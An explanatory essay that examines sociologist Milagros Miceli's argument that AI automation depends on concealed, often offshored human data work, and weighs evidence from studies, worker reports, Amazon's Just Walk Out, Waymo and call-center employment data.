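# Milagros Miceli on the human labor behind claims of AI automation

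## What does Miceli claim about automation, and which ideas does she build on?

Milagros Miceli is a sociologist and computer scientist who studies the people whose work goes into AI systems. According to her profile at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), she is a research lead there, heads a unit on data, algorithmic systems and ethics at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, and lectures at the Technical University of Berlin.

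Miceli studies data work. Ingo Dachwitz gives a simple example in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories* (2024), an interview with Miceli for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Before a program can recognize cats, people have to label the cats in a series of photographs, which the program then learns from. Data work includes more than this labeling, or annotation. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, a study of outsourced workers in Venezuela and Argentina, Miceli and Posada (2022) define it as the collection, curation, classification, labeling and verification of data. Miceli usually discusses data workers together with content moderators, who screen violent and abusive material.

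Her claim about automation is that systems sold as running on their own depend on this work, and that the companies selling them gain by keeping it out of sight. She has made the claim piece by piece, in essays and interviews since 2022, and it separates into four parts:

- Dependence: nobody can build or maintain AI systems without data work.
- Persistence: the tasks change over time, but the need for workers does not go away.
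- Concealment: companies hide the workers on purpose, because hiding them pays.
- Relocation: work that companies describe as automated often moves to people in poorer countries, on worse terms.

The parts need different evidence, and a reader could accept one and reject another.

### The four parts of the claim

Miceli put the first part most plainly in July 2024, when she told Dachwitz, "There's no AI without the labor that goes into data collection." She also listed cleaning, annotation, algorithmic verification (people judging or correcting what a system has produced) and the work of moderators, and asked whether anyone would still use ChatGPT if slurs filled all its answers. Williams, Miceli and Gebru had made a similar case in the magazine Noema in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which described AI systems as "fueled by millions of underpaid workers", a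 line that the broadcaster KQED quoted.

"Dependence" on human labor can mean two things here. Training-time labor goes into a model before anyone uses it, while run-time labor continues as the system serves its users. A program trained on labeled cat photographs can still recognize cats after the people who labeled them have stopped working. A product built with the labor of thousands of annotators can therefore still work as advertised, and only run-time labor contradicts the advertisement. Miceli refers to the "development and maintenance" of systems, which covers both kinds of labor, but she doesn't specify how much of each a particular product needs.

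Her historical argument for dependence is looser. She observes that AI's advance over the past decade or so correlates with the growth of data-work platforms, which began with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that opened in 2005. But computing power and the supply of digital text grew over the same years, so the correlation alone doesn't show that AI's advance depended on data work.

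In April 2024, Miceli responded to predictions that AI will soon stop needing data workers. "The tasks may change, but the need for them is still there," she said in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data workers* (2024), adding that the need was growing. As evidence, she cited a World Bank report for an estimate of 150 to 430 million data workers worldwide and for exponential growth in the past decade.

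This figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Its upper end is almost three times its lower end, and the range matches the World Bank's 2023 estimate for all online gig workers, including freelance programmers and designers. A decade of growth also doesn't show that the growth will continue. Someone who expects data workers to become unnecessary could accept all of this evidence and reply that the need has peaked. To answer that, Miceli needs a reason why the work should keep coming back, and the ideas discussed below include some possible reasons.

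Miceli's boldest statements are about concealment, and the two most recent are available in English only at second hand. In a 2025 interview with National Geographic, which the technology site BGR reported in *Milagros Miceli, A World Expert In AI, Doesn't Use ChatGPT*, she gave a commercial motive: "Saying 'we create a fully autonomous AI' sells a lot more." In December 2025 the Argentine newspaper Ámbito covered a lecture she gave in Buenos Aires, and Asia Business Daily's *The Dark Side of the AI Industry* summarized Ámbito's account. In the lecture, she described the treatment of data workers, whom the industry hides and mostly employs on poor terms, as "not a mere side effect, but a deliberate institutional design strategy" for avoiding costs and responsibility. Her exact words may not have survived the translation and retelling, but the substance fits what she had already published.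 In 2022 Miceli and Posada wrote that keeping workers out of public view helps maintain a façade of AI as neutral, unbiased and efficient because no human seems to be involved.

Miceli's main example of how hiding workers could spare a company responsibility is OpenAI's use of Sama, an outsourcing firm, for data work in Kenya. The material harmed the workers' mental health, and some told her that post-traumatic stress had left them unable to take other jobs. She told the Weizenbaum Institute that when they asked for compensation, Sama replied that the material had come from OpenAI, and OpenAI replied that it had hired Sama and did not know the workers. This leaves injured workers with nobody to claim against. Strictly speaking, though, the outsourcing causes this problem, and would do so even if the workers' names were widely known.

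Non-disclosure agreements come closer to showing intent. Miceli said in July 2024 that most data workers have to sign them, and that some went without advice from a doctor or lawyer because they had heard that asking for it would break the agreement. She also described a content moderator in Essen who suffered retaliation after testifying in the German parliament about working conditions. Companies have ordinary reasons to use such agreements too, mainly to protect trade secrets. The evidence shows that companies keep workers quiet and benefit from their silence. It is harder to know from outside whether they set up the system for that purpose, so "deliberate" has the least direct support of any word in the claim.

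Her example of relocation in the National Geographic interview was Amazon's supermarkets without cashiers. BGR quotes her as saying that the technology "was not as autonomous as we were told". It needed people to monitor it, and she says such jobs go to poorer countries where work is less stable and pays less. Williams and Miceli (2023) report in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* that contractors in the United States earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya doing similar tasks for the same client earned less than $2. In Miceli's own studies in Argentina, Venezuela, Bulgaria and Syria, the clients were always in the United States or the European Union.

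A wage gap of this kind shows that companies put new work where labor is cheap, but not that the work was previously done somewhere else. Miceli says that the United States still has more data workers than any other single country, although most of the world's data workers live in the Global South. The supermarket case is different because a cashier's job already existed and someone far away took over part of it.

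Williams and Miceli want pay to depend on the nature of the work and the value it creates, wherever the worker lives. They call employers' standard answer on wages, that $2 goes a long way in Nairobi and that paying more would disrupt the local economy, a myth. Their position is a claim about fairness, and one can reject it while accepting every fact Miceli reports about where the work goes.

### Fauxtomation, ghost work and heteromation

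Other writers had already named much of what Miceli describes. The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation" in *The Automation Charade*, an essay for *Failure*, the fifth issue of the magazine Logic (2018). She starts with the 2013 strikes by American fast-food workers, part of a campaign that became known as the Fight for 15, after the $15 hourly wage it demanded. A conservative think tank, the Employment Policies Institute, responded with a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal warning that higher wages would mean more machines and fewer entry-level jobs. A few years later Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of McDonald's, announced that the prediction had come true, citing the touchscreen kiosks the chain was installing across the country.

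Taylor watched the company's video of the kiosks and saw very little automation. Customers typed in their own orders, which McDonald's had once paid a cashier to do, and employees carried the food to the tables. "Work has not disappeared from the restaurant floor," she writes, "but the person doing the work has changed." She calls this "fauxtomation", work that people still do, unseen or unpaid, under the label of automation.

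Taylor's larger argument is that calling work automated helps keep wages down. When an employer tells workers that a machine could do their job for nothing, those who believe it have less reason to hold out for better pay, and onlookers come to see the job as hardly worth paying for. This can happen even if the machine doesn't work or doesn't exist, which is what Taylor means when she calls automation "both a reality and an ideology". She finds a precedent in the historian Ruth Cowan's work on household appliances. Manufacturers sold vacuum cleaners and electric irons as labor-saving, but standards of cleanliness rose to match, and housewives ended up with more unpaid work.

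The restaurant story shows employers making the threat in public, but without wage data it doesn't show that anyone earned less as a result. The link between the threat and cheaper labor is therefore plausible but unproven. Taylor later turns to a topic closer to Miceli's own work. She argues that platforms like Facebook are bearable because hundreds of thousands of moderators look at the worst material first, many of them in the Philippines or India, where wages are comparatively low. Users who don't know about the moderators credit algorithms and think machines are smarter than they are.

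The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri coined the term "ghost work", the title of their 2019 book. Williams and Miceli explain it as the undervalued human labor behind the automation of websites and apps, labor that companies buy on demand in short tasks and often hide. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of self-checkout in shops, lists the workers' tasks as labeling training data, handling unusual cases and fixing errors in what algorithms produce.

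Gray and Suri also explain why such work keeps appearing. In what they call the paradox of automation's last mile, each advance in automation creates new tasks for people. Software takes over most of a job, and the company pays people to do the part that the software handles badly. When the software improves, the company tries it on something harder, which creates new work for people. Miceli gives an example that fits this well in Juana Garabano's interview *Trabajadores de la inteligencia artificial* (2023). Workers judge whether each automated film recommendation suits the viewer, a job that didn't exist before software recommended films.

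The paradox is the best support for Miceli's claim that human labor persists, though it supports a weaker version than hers. It implies that new human tasks will keep appearing but doesn't specify how many. It would hold even if ten people checked the output of a system that had replaced a thousand. Miceli's claim that the need for workers grows is about totals, so only counting can settle it.

The concept of "heteromation" comes from Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, scholars of computing and society. The name replaces the Greek prefix for "self" in "automation" with the one for "other", because other people keep the system running. *Pseudo-Automation* describes heteromation as an arrangement in which new technology needs human labor to yield value but also devalues that labor. The labor doesn't have to be hidden. For example, shoppers at a self-checkout know they are scanning their own groceries,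 and the shop still gets that work for free.

The three terms overlap enough that people treat them as interchangeable. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a paper on delivery robots, describes fauxtomation as invisible human effort that supports supposedly autonomous processes, more or less as a synonym for ghost work. That description fits Taylor's moderators but not her kiosks, where the person doing the work is standing in front of the screen.

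Researchers also disagree about why people remain in these systems. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), which surveys research on work and computing, says that automation cannot yet do the tasks, or cannot do them as cheaply. If that is the only reason, people will remain in each task only until models can do it well and cheaply enough. Nemer and Sobral (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, in a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes, that global inequality, platforms that devalue certain kinds of labor, and stories about automation also keep ghost work going. On their view, a job that a machine could do might still go to a person in a poor country who will do it for less.

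These two explanations are closely related, because cheap labor makes automation uneconomic. They differ once machines cost less than even the worst-paid annotator, because inequality alone then no longer keeps the job from being automated.

### What Miceli takes from these ideas, and where she departs from them

Miceli uses one of the three terms, ghost work. She cites Gray and Suri in the 2022 paper with Posada and in the 2023 essay with Williams. The word "fauxtomation" does not appear in that essay or in her interviews with Garabano, the Weizenbaum Institute and netzpolitik.org. The essay's notes do not mention Taylor, or Ekbia and Nardi. Her claim about concealment closely resembles Taylor's, but that is not evidence that she borrowed it.

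Miceli acknowledges Marx as a source. In July 2024 she told Dachwitz that the role of data workers recalls the "fundamental Marxist claim that only human labor can create surplus value", surplus value being what workers add beyond what they receive in wages. For anyone who accepts this claim, the continued need for human labor hardly requires evidence, because machines alone could never be a source of profit and capital will always need workers somewhere. Most economists today do not accept it. Miceli's factual claims can be true without the theory, but her argument that human labor will remain necessary then rests entirely on the headcounts and the last-mile argument.

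Miceli first departs from the ghost-work literature on scope. Williams and Miceli point out that people use the term "ghost work" mainly for annotation, and they describe three layers of hidden work that go well beyond it. One is the unpaid work of users, who train models when they solve a "not a robot" test or give a ChatGPT answer a thumbs up. They also put Amazon's delivery drivers in this layer, because the cameras and apps that monitor the drivers collect data for improving the same technology. This layer is very close to Taylor's kiosks and to heteromation, though Williams and Miceli mention neither. Another layer is impersonation, in which a person does a task that the customer believes a machine is doing. Their example is workers in Madagascar who watched the feeds from supposedly AI-powered security cameras. The last is the exploitation of vulnerable communities around the world.

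In the essay, Williams and Miceli treat impersonation as part of the business design of many start-ups, but some of their evidence is weak. They cite an investment firm's study of 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies, which found no evidence of AI in 40 percent of them, as a sign of how common concealed human labor is. The study is good evidence of exaggeration but little evidence of hidden workers, because a start-up without AI might be running ordinary software under a fashionable name.

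Following the researcher Noopur Raval, Miceli asks to whom the human labor behind AI is invisible. The workers, the outsourcing firm and the client who ordered the work all know about it. It is invisible to customers, journalists and academics, most of them in rich countries. Raval also asks what workers gain once such people have seen them. Miceli and Posada respond that the greatest need is to make the rest of the AI supply chain visible to the workers.

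When Miceli used the phrase "machine learning" in a 2019 interview with a data worker in Bulgaria, a man originally from Afghanistan, he asked her what it was. She told Garabano that people may spend whole days labeling pictures of kittens without knowing who the client is or what system will learn from them. They can't easily see that they are contributing to a very rich industry, which makes it harder for them to organize. Their lack of information may also make the data worse. Employees of the outsourcing firm in Argentina told Miceli and Posada that knowing more about the clients and their products would help them do the job better.

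Miceli considers exposure, which is most of what Taylor's essay asks for, only a start. "Visibility is a great thing, but it is not nearly enough," she said in April 2024, and she called for it to be followed by pressure on companies and politicians. She also wants academics, herself included, to stop doing all the talking. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which she heads, pays data workers to research their own workplaces and publish the results in whatever form they like. In *This is Capitalism*, a 2026 contribution, Luciana draws on her own experience and interviews with colleagues to describe outsourced work for Apple in Spain, including its monotony and productivity targets she calls impossible. The non-disclosure agreements make accounts like hers hard to get any other way. But because they come from people who chose to speak, they are much better evidence of what the work can be like than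 of how common such conditions are.

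## Where do people still work in systems sold as autonomous?

Miceli describes where people work in AI systems using a taxonomy by Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, three researchers based in France. In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020), they studied micro-work, the small paid tasks that online platforms hand out to large numbers of people. They collected 908 questionnaires from workers on the French platform Foule Factory and interviewed workers, clients and platform owners. They sorted the tasks into three kinds: preparation, which means generating and annotating the data a model learns from; verification of a trained model's output; and impersonation of the model itself.

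### From the first recording to daily use

A voice assistant shows how the tasks fit together. Its developer first needs recordings of many people speaking, so workers on Foule Factory read short French sentences aloud or recorded five ways of asking about the weather. Annotators then label such recordings, for example by the speaker's intention. Once the assistant is on sale, workers verify its output. A transcriber whom Tubaro and colleagues call J. spent six months listening to clips, most of them 3 to 15 seconds long, from users of a large company's assistant and correcting errors in the program's transcripts. The company had not told users about this work.

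As of May 2019, people standing in for the software placed up to a quarter of the calls from Google Duplex, an assistant that phoned restaurants to book tables. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up selling an email assistant that schedules meetings, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had written the program. The software then handled 80 percent of the work correctly and operators corrected the rest, but an operator still approved every reply before it was sent. Tubaro and colleagues say companies use people this way mainly because of cost. The most precise kind of annotation costs a few dollars per image, and a start-up may find it cheaper to pay people to do the whole task than to build a model for it.

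Miceli counts four tasks, because she separates generation from annotation. She told Garabano in 2023 that Tubaro and colleagues call the first task "data entry", which suggests that the data already exist and only need to be typed in. She prefers "data generation", because workers often produce the data with their own bodies and belongings. Clients ask them for selfies, photographs of their families, toilets or soap, and videos of themselves washing their hands. But their 2020 paper already uses the term "data generation", with voice recordings as its main example. Miceli's examples better show how far into a worker's home the requests can reach.

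The taxonomy has no separate category for content moderation. One worker in the French study checked terrorist videos for 30 hours a week after the attacks of 2015 and 2016. Tubaro and colleagues discuss her work under preparation because moderators' decisions train later filters, but moderators also keep such material from a platform's current users. Much of this work takes place in Africa. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study conducted with a moderators' union, found moderation operations in 43 of the continent's 55 countries and identified 17 major firms, which mainly serve North American and European clients.

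### Training-time and run-time labor

The taxonomy sorts tasks by what people do, but a product's autonomy depends on when they do it. A voice assistant's annotators do training-time labor. Once finished, the assistant would keep working without them, like the program trained on cat photographs, though it would slowly become outdated as people began asking about new things. Julie Desk's operators did run-time labor, and no customer would have received a reply without them.

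Verification can help improve a system or be part of running it. J. corrected transcripts after the assistant had already responded, so her work improved later versions and no user had to wait for it. Julie Desk's operators checked the output before the customer saw it. The taxonomy puts both under verification, but only the operators' work contradicts a claim that the assistant runs by itself. Moderation can also play either role. The Kenyan workers who labeled violent text for ChatGPT helped train the model, while someone who removes a live video is part of the service.

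The labor that goes into training AI is still good evidence about what AI costs to make and who deserves pay and credit for it. Tubaro and colleagues conclude that micro-work is a structural part of making AI and won't disappear as the technology matures. Their claim is about the industry, so it could be true even if every product on sale ran unattended.

### Just Walk Out and Waymo

Miceli's best-known example, Amazon's checkout system Just Walk Out, involves both kinds of labor, and the dispute about it is largely over how much of each it involved. Amazon opened its first public store with the system in Seattle in 2018, advertising shopping with no lines and no checkout. Cameras, sensors and machine learning would register what customers took from the shelves, and Amazon would charge them after they left.

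In April 2024, as Amazon was removing the system from its Fresh supermarkets in the United States, the technology news site The Information reported that the system had relied on more than 1,000 people in India to watch and label video and make sure charges were right. According to the report, about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review in 2022, while Amazon's internal target was at most 50.

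Amazon called this description inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labeled video to improve the system, and confirmed purchases in only "a small minority" of shopping visits, when the software could not tell with confidence what someone had taken. Amazon did not say how large that minority was. It also denied the claim, made in many retellings of the story, that people watched shoppers live.

The figure of 700 could include both training-time labor, such as labeling last week's video to improve the model, and run-time labor, such as settling a customer's bill. Even by Amazon's account, some bills waited for a person, so Miceli's statement that the system was less autonomous than advertised holds either way. The stronger claim that workers in India were doing the cashiers' job for most sales depends on one news report, covering one year, that Amazon disputes.

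Waymo's driverless taxis also need people while they run, but far fewer of them. When a car can't interpret a scene, such as a blocked lane, it sends a question and camera images to a remote assistance agent, who answers or suggests a path. Waymo says the car keeps driving itself and can reject the suggestion. In February 2026 the company told US Senator Ed Markey that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. It said roughly half of the agents were in the Philippines.

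The ratio slightly understates the human share. Some of the 3,000 cars are always parked or charging, and the 70 agents don't include the people who clean cars or recover stranded ones. Keeping 70 posts filled day and night also takes several times as many employees. Even so, 70 agents are too few to be secretly driving the cars. That doesn't show Waymo could manage without them, because a car that needs help once a day still needs it. Miceli's claim about dependence can therefore be true of Waymo even if little labor is involved. The posts in the Philippines also fit her claim about where such work goes.

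### What Miceli found in her own studies

Miceli's fieldwork is mostly about work done to train AI systems. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of observation at two annotation companies in 2019 and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. Both companies practice "impact sourcing", meaning they recruit from poor and vulnerable groups. The one in Buenos Aires employed around 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighborhoods, on regular salaries of $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, which left them far below the poverty line. The one in Sofia, Bulgaria, had three salaried employees and paid about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, by the picture. Most interviewees in Sofia were satisfied with the pay and the flexible hours, but many wanted steadier work.

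Miceli and colleagues found that annotators had little room for personal views, because clients decided what the labels would be. Earlier research had mostly traced biased labels to those views. In one project, a Spanish client sent the Sofia company photographs of damaged cars. Annotators picked the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. Ali, who briefed the team and reviewed its work, did not know what the labels were for. The founder believed they would be used to train an app for insurance claims.

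In one exception, a trial project in Buenos Aires, a potential client let the annotators invent the categories for vehicles entering a gas station. They agreed on five, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Several worried about what the client expected, and one reviewer said they weren't used to such ambiguity. A model trained on annotated data contains a good deal of human judgment, most of it the client's.

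In discussing relocation, Miceli describes the clients in her research as always American or European, but most clients of the Buenos Aires company in this study were large local or regional firms. The two companies may not be typical. The researchers chose impact-sourcing firms partly because they were the most open to being studied, and in Sofia the founder proposed the interviewees.

For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada studied three platforms used in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. The philosopher Michel Foucault used "dispositif" to mean an arrangement of language, practices and objects through which power operates. Miceli and Posada analyzed 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. They found that the instructions present the client's view of the world as normal, and that workers who badly need the income follow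 them. The software and performance scores also make it hard to deviate from the instructions.

*The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*, a 2025 paper by Ben Zefeng Zhang, Miceli and colleagues, draws on nine months of fieldwork in China. It introduces the term "precision labor" for the often hidden work of producing and demonstrating the accuracy that clients demand, and attributes much of the strain on workers to those demands. The accuracy figures reported for a dataset partly reflect how hard people worked to reach them.

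### What workers report about their own jobs

The Data Workers' Inquiry presents research by 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany, and the wider project spans nine countries.

In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Asia (2025) describes working in Nairobi as a "chat moderator" for a company called New Media Services. He exchanged romantic and sexual messages with customers for five cents a message. He usually had three to five invented profiles, and could be a student from California one day and a nurse the next. Several moderators shared each profile, and whoever took over had to read the earlier messages and continue without the customer noticing. A non-disclosure agreement kept him from telling his wife what he did.

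The preface says that Asia's tasks included "impersonating and training AI companions", but his own account is less certain. The profiles he describes were of people. He suspected that some customers took him for an AI, and later that the company was using his messages to train one, but it never told him. Customers sometimes asked whether he was real, so at least some thought they might be talking to a person. His account is strong evidence that the company deceived its customers about who was writing to them, but weak evidence of impersonation in the taxonomy's sense, which requires a customer who believes a machine is doing the work.

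Miceli told Garabano that workers often impersonate AI, for example by taking over a conversation when a chatbot fails and continuing as if they were the bot. The Duplex and Julie Desk cases confirm that companies have workers do this kind of impersonation, but they don't show how many companies do.

In her report on outsourced work for Apple in Spain, Luciana writes that her employer pays people differently according to the language they work in, which she calls illegal, and that Apple pits outsourcing firms against one another to lower prices. Her report also shows that some data work stays in rich countries. One reason, according to Tubaro and colleagues, is that companies can't easily send tasks abroad if they require a local accent or local knowledge. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, a report with Miceli as first author, finds that many Europeans do micro-work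 for AI.

These jobs can depend heavily on one client. Economía Digital's *TransPerfect ejecuta un ERE para 266 trabajadores* (October 2026) reported that the outsourcing firm TransPerfect was cutting 266 of its 1,054 jobs in Spain after losing a contract to train Apple's AI. Luciana does not name her employer, so it may not be TransPerfect.

### The Outlier study

The most recent evidence comes from outside Miceli's group. On October 15, 2026, DiPLab, a research group that includes Casilli and Tubaro, and Reversing.Works, a collective whose technical analyses support union action, published a report based on 35 interviews with European contributors to Outlier. Freelancers on this platform, owned by the American company Scale AI, help improve language models. A typical task is scoring a chatbot's answers to real queries, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una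 IA* (2026). This is verification, and mostly training-time labor, because the scores are used to improve the model.

*Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), an article in the Italian magazine IrpiMedia, reports that the platform Outlier releases tasks in batches that many workers see at once, and whoever clicks first gets the task. Workers don't know when the next batch will come, and Outlier doesn't pay them for waiting. They usually have about 20 minutes for a task, and those who ran over received half the pay. Recruitment ads promised up to $30 or $40 an hour, but the workers interviewed earned about €1,200 a month on average, which the article puts at 30 percent below the cost of living.

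The researchers also identified 16 software tools that track the workers, and say the tools pass data to other companies without valid consent. The privacy organization noyb and others filed five complaints with European regulators on October 27. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. As of early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing. *Data work is too secretive* (Tech Policy Press) quotes the company's position on working conditions, which is that contributors "choose when and how much they work". This is compatible with the workers' account, because people can be free to log on at any hour and still find no work.

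The interviews covered only thirty-five of Outlier's 900,000 freelancers, which weakens the average income figure more than the findings about how the platform works. The batch system and the unpaid waiting are features of the platform, so a few workers who describe them in the same way are enough to establish that they exist. The average income, however, depends on who agreed to an interview, and thirty-five other contributors might have earned much more or much less. Miceli's own studies, like the Inquiry, can likewise show how companies organize data work but not how common any practice is, and larger samples recruited in the same way wouldn't help much.

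### How many people do this work?

Miceli cites a World Bank estimate as a count of data workers. The estimate comes from the Bank's 2023 report *Working Without Borders*, by Namita Datta and colleagues, and its exact range is 154 to 435 million people, or 4.4 to 12.5 percent of the global labor force. It covers everyone who finds paid tasks through a platform and delivers them over the internet, including freelancers whose work has nothing to do with AI. Tubaro and colleagues had warned in 2020 that studies of platform work often combine micro-work with freelancing, which hides micro-work's connection to AI.

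The figure also leaves out salaried data workers, like those in Buenos Aires, because it estimates only gig work. It is therefore neither a count of data workers nor a safe upper limit on their number, though the freelancers it includes make it much more likely to be too high than too low.

Narrower worldwide figures are vague. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ, refers to "millions of human workers". Outlier's 900,000 freelancers make this plausible, but adding up the platforms' own totals would overstate the number of workers, because many people join several platforms or hardly work after signing up. In 2021 the labor researchers Otto Kässi, Vili Lehdonvirta and Fabian Stephany estimated that online labor platforms had 163 million registered profiles. Only about 14 million of these had ever obtained work, and 3.3 million had completed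 at least ten projects or earned $1,000. These numbers, too, include freelancers outside AI.

Supply chains make these workers harder to count. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* quotes Casilli on an American company whose order could pass through Chinese, Japanese and Spanish platforms before reaching workers in France. Definitions also vary, and a count limited to annotators would leave out people whom platforms pay to like posts or watch videos. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) include them in *Data Work in Egypt*, on the grounds that such clicks train recommendation systems.

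The best narrow estimates cover single countries. For France, Clément Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli estimated in 2019 that about 15,000 people did micro-work at least once a week, about 50,000 at least once a month, and more than 260,000 occasionally. The largest estimate is over 17 times the smallest, although all three cover the same kind of work in the same country.

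## Does AI replace workers or move the work elsewhere?

Miceli doesn't deny that companies dismiss people and cite AI as the reason. But in the National Geographic interview, as BGR quotes it, she complained that something else is "not in the news as often as when people are kicked out". BGR doesn't specify what, but she most likely meant hiring elsewhere, because her example was the people in poorer countries who monitored Amazon's shops. She also said that AI could create jobs that are "less interesting and more precarious".

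Miceli's overall argument is that the public hears about the jobs AI eliminates but not the ones it creates, and that the new jobs are duller and less secure. The argument includes no estimate of how many jobs are lost or created, so it is consistent with either a large net loss or a large net gain.

### Casilli's stronger claim

Antonio Casilli, who co-wrote the taxonomy that Miceli uses, does argue that the need for human labor grows as AI progresses (*The More AI Progresses, the Greater the Need for Human Labor*, a 2024 interview). He says automation mostly turns jobs into smaller, cheaper tasks that people still do. In *The myth of automation*, a 2025 interview with Casilli, Arets calls the result a "degraded form of work" and adds that Casilli doesn't see robots replacing workers.

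Casilli bases much of his case on failed forecasts. He says studies between 2013 and 2024 predicted that robots would replace 46 or 47 percent of jobs, and he observes that global unemployment hasn't risen and that people were working more than ever in 2025. The best known study, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne in 2013, estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, but it didn't forecast how many would disappear. Unemployment can also stay stable while machines replace workers. Around 1900, about 40 percent of American workers were in farming, and today fewer than 2 percent are. Machines replaced farm labor, and the workers or their children found other jobs.

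Casilli's point about tasks is better. Forecasters divide an occupation into tasks, and if they expect AI to take over 60 percent of them, they conclude that the job will disappear. In practice, he says, the employees often get new tasks. Economists often cite bank tellers as an example. Cash machines took over much of a teller's work, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and for decades employed more tellers. That outcome depended on the banks wanting more branches. If software takes over 60 percent of ten employees' work and their employer has nothing else for them to do, four people can do the rest.

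### A worked example

A system can replace labor even if it still depends on hidden workers, as a hypothetical shop illustrates.

Suppose the shop has 2,000 checkouts a day and a cashier spends two minutes on each. That is about 67 hours of work, or $1,000 at $15 an hour. The shop then installs cameras and software, and remote staff who earn $2 an hour spend one minute on each sale that needs review. The figures are made up, but the wages reflect the pay gap that Williams and Miceli describe, and the review rates reflect the disputed numbers for Amazon's shops.

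| Arrangement (invented figures) | Hours of work a day | Wages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers handle every sale | 67 | $1,000 |
| Remote staff review 70% of sales | 23 | $47 |
| Remote staff review 5% of sales | under 2 | about $3 |

Both automated versions use hidden labor, and a journalist who exposed it in either would be right. But even when staff review 70 percent of sales, hours fall by almost two-thirds and total pay falls by 95 percent. Hours would stay the same only if each review took nearly three minutes, which is longer than the checkout it replaced.

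The example also shows why Miceli is right to look at wages as well as software. If the shop could buy all 67 hours of checkout work at $2 an hour and used no software, its wage bill would be $133. If it used the software but paid reviewers $15 an hour, the bill at 70 percent review would be $350, so low wages would save the shop more than automation. At 5 percent review, automation would save more, because the bill at $15 an hour would be $25.

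Counting only the hidden workers can also be misleading. If three such shops adopt the system at 70 percent review, their reviewers work a total of 70 hours a day, more than the cashiers in any one shop did. Reviewing would look like a growing occupation, although the three shops together have lost 130 hours of work a day. The growth in data work that Miceli cites is therefore compatible with a large net loss of labor.

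This arithmetic leaves out the people who label video to train the software, though one trained model can serve many shops. It also leaves out the extra shops the company might open because checkouts are cheaper, which would need people to stock the shelves. We would need employment data to know whether such effects make up for the lost hours.

### Call centers

Call centers are a useful test case because companies have been moving this work to poorer countries for decades and chatbots now do some of it. If companies were only moving the jobs, the number worldwide would stay about the same. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts global headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only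 in the latest eight.

The decline began in rich countries, as you would expect if the work were moving abroad. But call centers in middle-income countries didn't gain enough work to offset it. Before ChatGPT's release, their headcount rose and fell with other office and administrative jobs in the same countries. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing. A general economic slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots from other changes specific to call centers, such as a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic. The big operators say they expect savings from AI. TP, a global call center company, is aiming to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a program of AI and cost cutting.

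The Philippines is the main contrary case. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports the industry association's count of 1.62 million full-time employees in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, and its forecast of 1.73 million for 2026. The association's president said this growth counters the notion that AI displaces workers. The association has an interest in that conclusion because it has to persuade clients and recruits that the industry has a future.

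Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that AI displaced nobody. As the economist JC Punongbayan explains in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), companies can cut some positions while adding others, and they might have hired more people without AI. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. At that rate, a company with the same number of issues needs about 13 percent fewer hours, so employment stays steady only if clients bring in more work. Philippine companies may have gained enough work, since their executives named new clients and bigger contracts with existing ones as the two main sources of growth in 2025.

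Philippine growth and a global decline can both be real. Work may be moving to the Philippines from countries where it costs more, even as the total shrinks. AI could be helping it move. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that companies can hire across borders more easily once software removes language barriers. The two sources also count different things. The Philippine category includes accounting, human resources and "trust and safety", the industry's term for work such as content moderation. A company could lose telephone agents, hire moderators and still report growth. That would fit Miceli's argument, but the published totals don't show whether it is happening.

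### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use ADP payroll records of millions of American workers, up to June 2026. They compare employment in occupations more exposed to AI, where it could do or assist with more of the work, with employment in less exposed ones. They find no widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap was 16 percent in the November 2025 version. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

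Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. This complicates Miceli's point about the news. She is probably right that layoffs get more coverage than hiring abroad, but news coverage can also miss job losses when a company stops recruiting juniors, because there are no layoffs to announce.

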